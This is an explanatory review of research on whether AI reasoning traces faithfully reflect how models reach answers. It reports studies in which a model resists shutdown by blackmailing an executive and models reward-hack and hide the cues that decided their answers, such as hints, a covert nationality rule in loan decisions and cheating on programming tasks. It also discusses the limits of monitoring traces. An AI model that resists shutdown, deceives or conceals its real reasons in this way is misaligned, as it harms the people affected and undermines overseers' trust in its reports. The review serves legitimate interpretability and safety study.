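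That is only a correlation, so they changed the habits directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces with chosen combinations of habits, briefly trained Llama to imitate them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After imitating traces with backtracking, Llama matched or overtook Qwen. It did just as well when every imitated trace showed the right habits but ended in a wrong solution. Training on the placeholder tokens described earlier did not produce this gain, and when Qwen imitated traces with empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the habits it already had.

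In one condition, Llama started with all four habits, and reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking while subgoals and backward chaining faded. But subgoals and backward chaining survived when each was paired only with backtracking, so whether a habit survives training depends partly on which others are available.

To test whether the effect required Countdown examples, the researchers rewrote mathematical web pages into two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four habits and one nearly free of them. Llama caught up with Qwen after training on the rich set but improved little after training on the other.

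These experiments are good evidence that the habits in a model's text before reinforcement learning affect how much it improves, but weaker evidence about what those habits do inside the network. Llama may have learned to make several attempts in a row, which helps in Countdown whether or not the model performs the checks it describes between attempts.

### Trees and graphs

Counts ignore the order of the steps, and several groups have tried to recover it. Hu and colleagues review work that uses a language model to rebuild traces as trees, with a new branch wherever the trace switches to another approach. In these trees, reasoning models explore and check more than base models. Their higher accuracy comes mainly from the variety of paths they try, and less from making fewer errors per step.

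Other studies in the survey combine similar steps into a single node and link the nodes in the order they appear in the trace, so a trace that returns to an earlier idea forms a cycle. The graphs of reasoning models have more cycles and a larger diameter, which is the distance between the two nodes furthest apart. They are also closer to "small-world" networks, in which nodes form tight clusters but only a few links separate one cluster from another. These properties correlate with model size, task difficulty and accuracy.

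Unlike counts alone, graphs can distinguish a trace that revisits its ideas from one that keeps adding new ones. But longer traces have more opportunities to form cycles, and harder problems produce longer traces. A correlation between cycles and accuracy therefore does not establish that revisiting ideas improved accuracy.

### Do "aha" moments and self-checks change answers?

In the famous "aha moment" from R1-Zero's trace, the model seems to notice its own mistake and recover. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments in more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour. GPT-4o then marked the traces in which the model switched strategies.

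Only about 6.3% of traces contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more common or more useful as training went on. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for traces without one.

This comparison exaggerates the difference because, by the paper's counts, over 80% of the traces with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14% with a shift and 33% without. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. Even this gap does not mean that shifts do harm, because a model may shift when an attempt is already going badly.

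The models were also weak. The smallest one's mathematics score rose only from 31% to 35% during training, so there may have been little self-correction to find. The detector relied on explicit cues such as "wait", so it would miss a change of strategy that the model did not state.

The models' own changes of course seldom helped, but prompting them to reconsider can. When the researchers ran the models a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, while 23,500 right ones became wrong.

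In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find every point where a trace reached a possible final answer, and called everything after the first such point "reflection". Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easier problems.

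This definition leaves out checks made before a first answer. In the Countdown trace, only "That works" comes after a full solution. The two checks that rejected 22 and 56 come earlier, and a model that searches in writing needs them. Kang and colleagues therefore show only that checking after a first answer does little, not that self-checking in general does little.

They also tested how reflection in training data affects a model. They cut successful traces off after the first, second, and up to the sixth appearance of an answer, then trained models to imitate each version, with the same number of tokens in every set. Models trained on the most reflective traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the least reflective ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on passages that look like error correction can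 therefore improve a model in ways other than teaching it to correct errors.

### Training on another problem's reasoning

Ordinary prose is hard to grade step by step, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task where a program can check every line of the trace. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps to the goal, then considers that cell's neighbours. A program replayed each log and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as stepping into a wall.

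Each model learned from 500,000 mazes. In the normal training set, every maze came with its own search log and the correct path. In the swapped set, every maze kept its correct path but got the log of a different maze. The researchers then continued training with GRPO, rewarding correct solutions. The table gives accuracy on new mazes of the type each model trained on, and in brackets the share of correct answers that followed a fully valid log:

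| Type of maze | Logs in training | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without loops | Own | 79.9% (97.1%) | 89.6% (98.2%) |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% (0%) | 99.5% (0%) |
| Randomly placed walls | Own | 56.2% (81.1%) | 89.1% (43.4%) |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1% (0%) | 98.5% (0%) |

A model trained only on loop-free mazes and their solutions, without logs, reached just 10%. So the logs helped, but they did not have to describe the right maze. On mazes with random walls, GRPO greatly improved the model's answers while its logs became less valid, as one might expect when the reward does not depend on the log.

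Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from a consistent format. As they swapped more of the logs, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%.

The result shows only that a trace can be irrelevant to the answer, not that the traces of ordinary reasoning models are, because swapped training teaches a model that the log's content does not matter. The validity test is also strict, since one invalid operation makes a whole log of thousands of tokens invalid. On mazes without loops, the normally trained model's correct answers nearly always came with a valid log. But in a separate test on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, only about half of the correct answers did.

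Trace length was also an unreliable sign of effort. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the search A* needed was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on mazes of another type.

The same group extended the work by training existing language models, Llama and Qwen, to answer ordinary questions (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). The training data paired correct answers with either correct or incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on incorrect reasoning did better. In another study, people rated R1's long, wandering traces the hardest to understand of the kinds they saw, yet those traces were the most useful for training a smaller model.

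### Replacing the reasoning with dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) went further in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* and removed the content of the trace. Their task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. They trained a tiny transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. Half the examples had a chain of thought that listed the sums of all pairs, and the other half had a row of dots instead.

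With 12 strings, the model answered every test problem correctly after writing only dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, which was close to guessing. With dots, the activations at one position can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes the sum.

The model needed specific training to do this. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model that answered immediately. It also failed in eight of nine runs when the written examples used a more natural method, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A network can compute all the pair sums in 3SUM in parallel, but dots do not help it carry a result from one step to the next.

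At the time, commercial models gained nothing from dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two much larger open models now benefit from them without special training. On small systems of equations, dots between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots also helped Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, when the researchers suppressed its normal reasoning, and the model could write the filler itself. But Qwen 3 480B, another large model, gained only slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

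These models computed something useful while writing text that no label sensibly describes. A model could do the same while writing fluent sentences, and a labeller would then classify the sentences and miss the computation.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In the maze and dot experiments, researchers trained models on strange data. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) at the Santa Fe Institute instead tested three commercial reasoning models as they were, using 480 visual puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, one number per colour, and had to state the rule along with the finished grid.

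In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest. This rule fits all the examples and happens to give the right answer, although the numbers are arbitrary codes for colours.

About 27% of the correct grids from OpenAI's o3 came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. This comparison is a little unfair to the models because people saw pictures, so they could not have used the colour codes, and because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. When o3 received pictures too, it stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid (40% of puzzles versus 29%).

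The stated rule is part of the answer, not the trace, which these companies do not publish in full. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the grid agreed with the rule. The rule is therefore a plausible account of how the model produced the grid, but a model could also find the grid first and then write a rule to match.

A later benchmark, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), makes lucky shortcuts harder by using 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best open model tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If successes were spread evenly and at random, a model with 63.5% accuracy would solve all ten only about 1% of the time, so the models seem to find a workable rule for some puzzles. On many others, they either find a rule that covers only some cases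 or have trouble applying the right one, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Are the traces reasoning?

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati explains such results as "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a trace fills the model's context with text that makes a suitable continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory. The words need not describe any steps that lead to the answer.

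Kambhampati and colleagues argue on these grounds that researchers should stop calling traces "thoughts". They accept that the tokens help the model, and that some passages may make sense as reasoning. Their objection is to relying on that, especially because in one of their experiments people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers. They propose, as a speculation, that training teaches the model to extend its own prompt. For a task $T$, it learns to write an addition $A$ such that

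$$P(\text{solves } T \mid T + A) > P(\text{solves } T \mid T)$$

This condition does not require $A$ to be readable. A sound, step-by-step derivation would also satisfy it, so the formula is compatible with both sides of the dispute.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismissed much of the critical work from 2025 and said that work's best-known result came from a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete.

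That result came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models increasingly large puzzles and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, the models wrote more as the puzzles got harder and then began to write less, although they had tokens left.

Critics said that the test partly measured how long a list a model could write without a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles, the models had to write out every move, and $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023. Critics also said that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

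According to Bubeck, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer show the collapse. Kambhampati agrees that the old failures no longer show what models can do, but disagrees with Bubeck about why. He thinks Apple's researchers had found the limit of what the models' training covered, and that newer models have extended this limit.

Results from better models do rebut the claim that reasoning models break down on simple puzzles. In May 2026, for instance, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This is hard to explain with any simple version of the retrieval hypothesis, because nobody had written the solution down. The merged steps in the previous section, which a small model invented during training, are hard to explain for the same reason. Kambhampati can reply that the model combines familiar steps, but the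 hypothesis is then difficult to test unless it specifies which new problems could not be solved that way.

However, a model's success does not show that its traces describe how it reached its answers. The maze models trained on swapped logs also gave excellent answers. Outsiders also cannot easily examine the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their raw traces. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so labels for its steps would reflect the editing more than the model's reasoning.

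### Different procedures behind the same text

Three different models could write the Countdown trace above word for word. One searches for the answer as it writes, another has the answer before it starts writing, and the third retrieves the pattern of attempts from a similar puzzle and fills in the new numbers. Their answers, labels and transition graphs would be identical, so none of these can distinguish the three models.

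More traces will distinguish these models only if the models write different things on some other problem. For example, a puzzle unlike any in the training data might cause the third model to make mistakes. Distinguishing the first two would probably require intervening on the text.

Behavioural studies can still establish facts that don't depend on how the network works internally. Gandhi and colleagues changed how much Llama learned by changing the habits in its text, without knowing how the network produced them. Kang and colleagues used their finding about late reflection to end the reasoning once a trace contained a few plausible answers. This cut the number of reasoning tokens by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2.9%.

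## Testing whether the written steps cause the answer

A model that searches in writing and a model that has the answer from the start can produce the same Countdown trace. To tell them apart, researchers change the trace and check whether the answer changes too. They make four main kinds of change, which answer different questions:

| Change | Example from the Countdown trace | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
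| Cut the trace short and force an answer | Stop after "Too high" | Can the model already give its answer at this point? |
| Edit a step | Change 5 × 7 = 35 to 5 × 7 = 36 | Does the model use what the step contains? |
| Delete a step | Remove "keep the 3 for last" | Does the model need this step if it has the others? |
| Resample a step | Have the model write that sentence again and continue from there | Does this step change where the reasoning goes? |

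*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports early versions of the cutting and editing tests. Models' reliance on the trace varied considerably between tasks and was not strongly related to how much the trace improved accuracy.

### The point where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, took traces from three open reasoning models and cut them off after every sentence. At each cut, they ended the reasoning, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence in what it wrote next. They left out problems the model could solve without a trace.

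Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 500 competition problems, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

Scalena and colleagues then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and forced the model to answer. It kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%. They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

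That is slightly overstated. When the errors came after the boundary, the model could still read the unaltered first part, which was enough to produce the answer. But 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers were wrong, so the model does not ignore the later text. That text seems redundant as long as it is correct.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn truncation into a score for the whole trace. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after reading the question and the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. The Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is

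$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

A Bernoulli distribution covers two outcomes, here whether or not the model gives this answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ by comparing each with their average. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap.

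Suppose a trace has four tokens and the final probability is 0.9. If the probability is already 0.9 after each token, every term is zero and so is CIR. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, so each of the first three terms is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53$$

The fourth term is zero, and CIR is 3 × 0.53 / 4 ≈ 0.40 bits.

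A second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), measures whether another reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers removed the answer from the trace and had the language model GPT-4o-mini work it out twice, once from the question and the trace and once from the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The score is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every step. A clear solution that the model did not use would have high SR and low CIR, and vague text that the model depends on would have the reverse.

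Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. The scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The model may not have needed a trace for many of these tasks. To check, the researchers also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average about 5 points less accurate than those trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score was high, they were 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, as its trace.

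The result does not hold for every task. On the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. RLVR can therefore make a model depend more on its trace, and it seems to do so when problems require written work.

### Training models to use their traces

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to train the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write solutions, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the answers. With 64 solutions, CIR after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to at least 50%.

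The other remedy, adding either CIR or SR to the reward, needs no worked solutions. Adding either one tended to raise both scores while accuracy stayed about the same. To check whether models were getting a high SR by copying the question into the trace, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question before scoring, and the gains remained.

A different group, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got much worse results from rewarding CIR. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others:

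| Training | Average trace length | Informative steps | Accuracy on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for right answers | 1,890 tokens | 52% | 41.8% |
| With CIR added | 316 tokens | 31% | 34.2% |
| With the CRoS score added | 1,762 tokens | 54% | 46.8% |

The untrained model got 37.0% on the new tasks, so training with CIR added made the model worse at them. The researchers explain that cutting a trace also removes information, and that a model can exploit this by writing traces that contain little of it and leave the answer close to a guess.

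Rewarding CIR can also discourage a model from checking its answer, because the formula lowers the score when the model reaches the answer before the last token. In the four-token example, a trace that doesn't reveal the answer until the last token scores 0.40. If the model reaches the answer after three tokens and uses the fourth to check it, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the score falls to 0.27. It is less clear why the first group did not run into this problem, but their 1,024-token limit on traces and their different models and tasks may have made it less likely.

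The CRoS score shuffles the lines of a trace instead of cutting them, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This keeps the content of each line, but it tests only whether the order matters. In the Countdown trace, we could swap the two failed attempts without affecting the answer, even if the model needed both to find the solution. The starting model also computes the score throughout training, so a high score does not show that the trained model depends on the trace in the same way. Using the score as a reward also made the model give in to suggested answers more often and made it less likely to decline questions that have no answer.

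### Resampling from a sentence

Forcing an answer can also miss the importance of steps that affect the answer only later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits and gets 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually leads it to 19. If we cut the trace at that sentence and force an answer, the answer is still wrong because the model has not done the conversion yet.

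Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue. For each sentence $S$, they generated 100 continuations that start after it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes a new sentence $T$ instead. They kept only the cases where $T$ differs from $S$ in meaning, according to a measure of text similarity. The importance of the sentence is

$$\mathrm{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

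where $A$ is the final answer with the original sentence and $A'$ the final answer with a different one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measured drift from the base model in the calculation with two strategies. If the model ends on 19 in 90% of continuations with the original sentence but in only 50% with a different one, and on 20 in all the others, the importance is

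$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

This is a small randomized experiment because the text before the sentence is the same in both groups and only random sampling determines what the model writes next.

The researchers applied the method to 20 traces from a distilled 14-billion-parameter model, averaging 144 sentences each. Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest importance, while calculations and recalled facts had less. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer, calculations affected the answer most.

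The two results are compatible because once the model has written a plan to convert the number to decimal, it will do the conversion in almost any continuation. If we replace one line of the calculation, the model usually reaches the same result another way, but if we replace the plan, it may never start the calculation and stay with 20. An expression of doubt can have a similar effect by making the model return to a step it would otherwise have accepted. A calculation may therefore have low importance even though the answer requires it, because the model would have carried it out anyway.

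The model solved each of the ten problems 25–75% of the time. This variation was necessary because no sentence can have a high score if the model always gets the same answer. But it means the results may not apply to problems that are easy for the model.

### Decorative steps

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how many steps in a trace have any effect on the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, then made the model answer immediately after it. They did this once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text also changed. A step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of its effect in the two settings.

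The second setting is meant to catch redundant steps. Suppose a model calculates an answer and then repeats the calculation as a check. With the earlier text intact, it might give its original answer with probability 0.95 after a correct check and 0.94 after an altered one. The difference is only 0.01 because the model can still read the first calculation, so this setting alone would make the check look useless. If the first calculation contains errors, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.10, a difference of 0.50. The score is the average of the two differences, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 ≈ 0.26.

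Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces were decorative, as were about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Decorative steps included calculations and self-checks, and they alternated with steps that had a real effect. When the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron's traces and had the model answer again, it kept most of its accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that people should be careful when reviewing traces, because the text may not be linked to the final output.

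However, these percentages probably overstate how much of a trace is useless. The researchers forced an answer right after each step, so the score leaves out any later effects. In the Countdown trace, the model would probably fail if it had to answer right after "keep the 3 for last", whatever that step contained, so the step would score close to zero. Yet the step could be why the model tries 5 × 7 next. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as expected if the test misses delayed effects.

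Deleting steps does not solve this problem either. If we remove the plan after the model has written 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, the answer will stay the same, but the model might not have written that line without the plan. The experiment shows that much of the text in a finished trace is no longer necessary for the answer.

The effect of corrupting steps also depends on the task. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting the steps that a detector had flagged changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points overall. The same corruption lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark whose steps depend closely on each other.

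### How models repair edited traces

A model that keeps reasoning after an edit may correct the damage. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested this with nine open reasoning models. The researchers interrupted correct traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting an invented mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued from the edited text eight times, and they counted it as robust if most continuations reached the right answer.

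The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest one did less well and early edits did more harm than late ones. After a passage about the American Civil War, one model wrote "Let me refocus" and returned to its problem about a two-digit number. Such expressions of doubt became much more common right after an edit and fell back to their normal level within about five sentences. Recovering from random Wikipedia paragraphs made traces at least 50% longer for every model, and more than seven times as long for the smallest one.

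The model used hundreds of tokens to undo the edit, so judging by the answer alone would wrongly suggest that the edited step did not matter. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because it included only problems that all the models had already solved. A model that can reliably solve a problem can start again after an interruption and still get it right.

An edit can also fail because it is unlike what the model would write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this using a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little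 effect on how often blackmail occurred. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the desired meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. A weak effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that such a step has no influence.

A model can also restate an idea later in the trace after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere later in the trace. Statements about self-preservation, such as the model declaring that its survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the model's decisions. Plans were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decisions more.

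The result for plans comes partly from the method itself. If we keep only traces in which the model never mentions a plan to threaten the executive, most will not end in a threat, whatever caused the difference. This selection exaggerates effects, so it cannot easily explain why statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The method also takes a lot of compute, with 100 continuations for each sentence, so for now it is better suited to studying finished traces than to monitoring a model as it works.

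### Meaning, wording and copied answers

If an edit changes the answer, the model may have followed the reasoning in the edited step, but it may also have reacted to the wording or copied a number.

Von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the trace up to the point of interruption. In mathematics, this did more damage than any of their other changes, including adding false facts, although a check of 100 paraphrases confirmed that they kept the meaning. The paraphrases removed much of the hesitation. About 15% of the sentences in a normal trace express doubt, compared with about 7–8% in paraphrased traces, both before and after the interruption. The models continued in this more confident style and, in most cases, wrote much less. The original text had therefore helped the models partly through its hesitant tone, which encouraged them to keep checking.

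When a worked solution ends in a line such as "The answer is 24", a model can copy the answer from that line instead of using the steps before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B solutions to school mathematics problems and corrupted the last third of each one. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, but the same corruption lowered it by only 4 points after Garcia removed just the answer line from the solutions. This suggests that most of the original drop came from the answer line rather than the last reasoning steps. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always got the problem wrong when they read correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer line. A model with 32 billion parameters followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time, so copying may be less of a problem in tests of larger models.

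Garcia recommends that researchers running such experiments measure how well the model answers from the question alone, note where the solutions state the answer, and corrupt every part of the text instead of only one. The first check matters because a model that can solve the problem without the written steps will look robust to any change in them.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines copying in models that choose movements from images. If researchers insert a reasoning trace that says "turn right" and the model turns right, it may just have repeated the words. The study therefore also included plausible but wrong traces, and performance collapsed about as much as before. It concludes that the models follow the reasoning's conclusion, but they could do so without using the steps that lead to it.

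Most of the tests above count any change from the original answer, so they can't distinguish a model that uses the edited step from one that the edit merely disrupts. A stricter test would predict the new answer. If we change 35 to 36, for example, a model that relies on its text should answer 39. A model that still answers 38 may have detected the error or may have had the answer before writing the steps, and we may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

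## What the written trace leaves out

The experiments in the previous section edit the trace to see how the answer changes. In a hint test, researchers instead ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a cue that points to one of the options the second time, and then examine the trace. If the model answers D without the cue and C with a cue pointing to C, the cue has probably changed its answer. A trace that reflects what produced the answer should therefore mention the cue.

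### Hints that change the answer

In April 2025, Anthropic published a hint test of two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more worrying. In one, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system, stated the answer, and left it to the model whether to use it. Some hints pointed to the right answer and others to a wrong one. The researchers took the cases in which the model had used the hint and counted how often its trace mentioned it:

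| Type of hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | 25% | 39% |
| The class that includes unauthorized access | 41% | 19% |

Traces that left out the hint were on average much longer than traces that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions. The models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

Such a test has to allow for chance, since a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 6 would have switched without any hint. The hint then accounts for about 24 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint in 6 traces, the rate is 6/24, or 25%, not 6/30.

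Anthropic expected training on harder tasks to help, because a model that relies more on its trace might also put more of its reasons there. The researchers trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics and programming problems. At first the mention rate rose, by 63% on one benchmark and 41% on another relative to its starting level. Then it levelled off, and much more training did not raise it above 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or 20% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The calculation with two strategies gives a reason to expect such a limit, because mentioning the hint earns no reward unless it makes a right answer more likely.

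In a last experiment, the researchers built environments that rewarded the model for cheating, which meant choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the environments it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its traces. It often argued for the wrong answer instead. In one illustration, the model is given a question about what raises the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to fish. It argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

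### A loan officer that does not give its reason

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, looks at whether a model writes down a rule it learned through reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO to train the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend whether to approve a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The reward depended mainly on a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

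The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses after training, compared with 42.8% before, usually in summaries of the application.

For two applications that differed only in nationality, the model gave different assessments of the same shortfall instead of stating its rule. Both applications came from a 65-year-old administrator who earned $63,265 a year and spent $64,355. The model called the $1,090 shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian, outweighed by a stable job, but treated it as a sign of financial strain for the American. Either trace looks like ordinary reasoning on its own, and the rule becomes visible only when we compare the two.

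The researchers then tested whether the trace affected the decision. They took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the trace the same, and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. Nationality therefore influenced the recommendation mostly by changing which arguments the model wrote. A trace can cause the answer and still leave out the fact that decided it, so the tests in the previous section cannot replace a hint test.

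The study repeated the experiment with other rules, including some that a loan officer could openly defend, such as approving people in certain occupations. Training only slightly changed how often the model cited the decisive attribute. Its explanations after training still rarely reflected the rule it followed, except when the rule was to approve applicants whose income exceeded their expenses. The model cited the attribute more often after training if citing it had correlated with right answers beforehand, and less often if citing it had correlated with wrong ones. GRPO affects any feature of the text in this way, but it cannot reinforce a reason that the model never writes.

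The setup may have encouraged the model to leave nationality out of its written reasoning. Developers had already trained it as a well-behaved assistant, which might make it less likely to cite nationality, and the instructions asked it to judge whether the applicant would repay, which invites financial reasons. A base model might mention nationality more readily.

### Simple cues and long plans

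Copying a hinted option takes very little computation. A reply to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post that summarizes Anthropic's experiment, objects that the unwritten part of the reasoning was small enough to fit easily into one forward pass, so the result should not greatly lower anyone's hopes for monitoring traces. The post limits its conclusion to settings where the model does not need a trace. Korbak and colleagues expect the most dangerous actions to require sophisticated planning, with the model using the trace as working memory.

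Some evidence supports the distinction. *Do models say what they learn?* reports a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that frontier reasoning models that had learned complex ways to cheat on programming tasks usually described the cheating in their traces. The loan rule, by contrast, only requires looking up one word.

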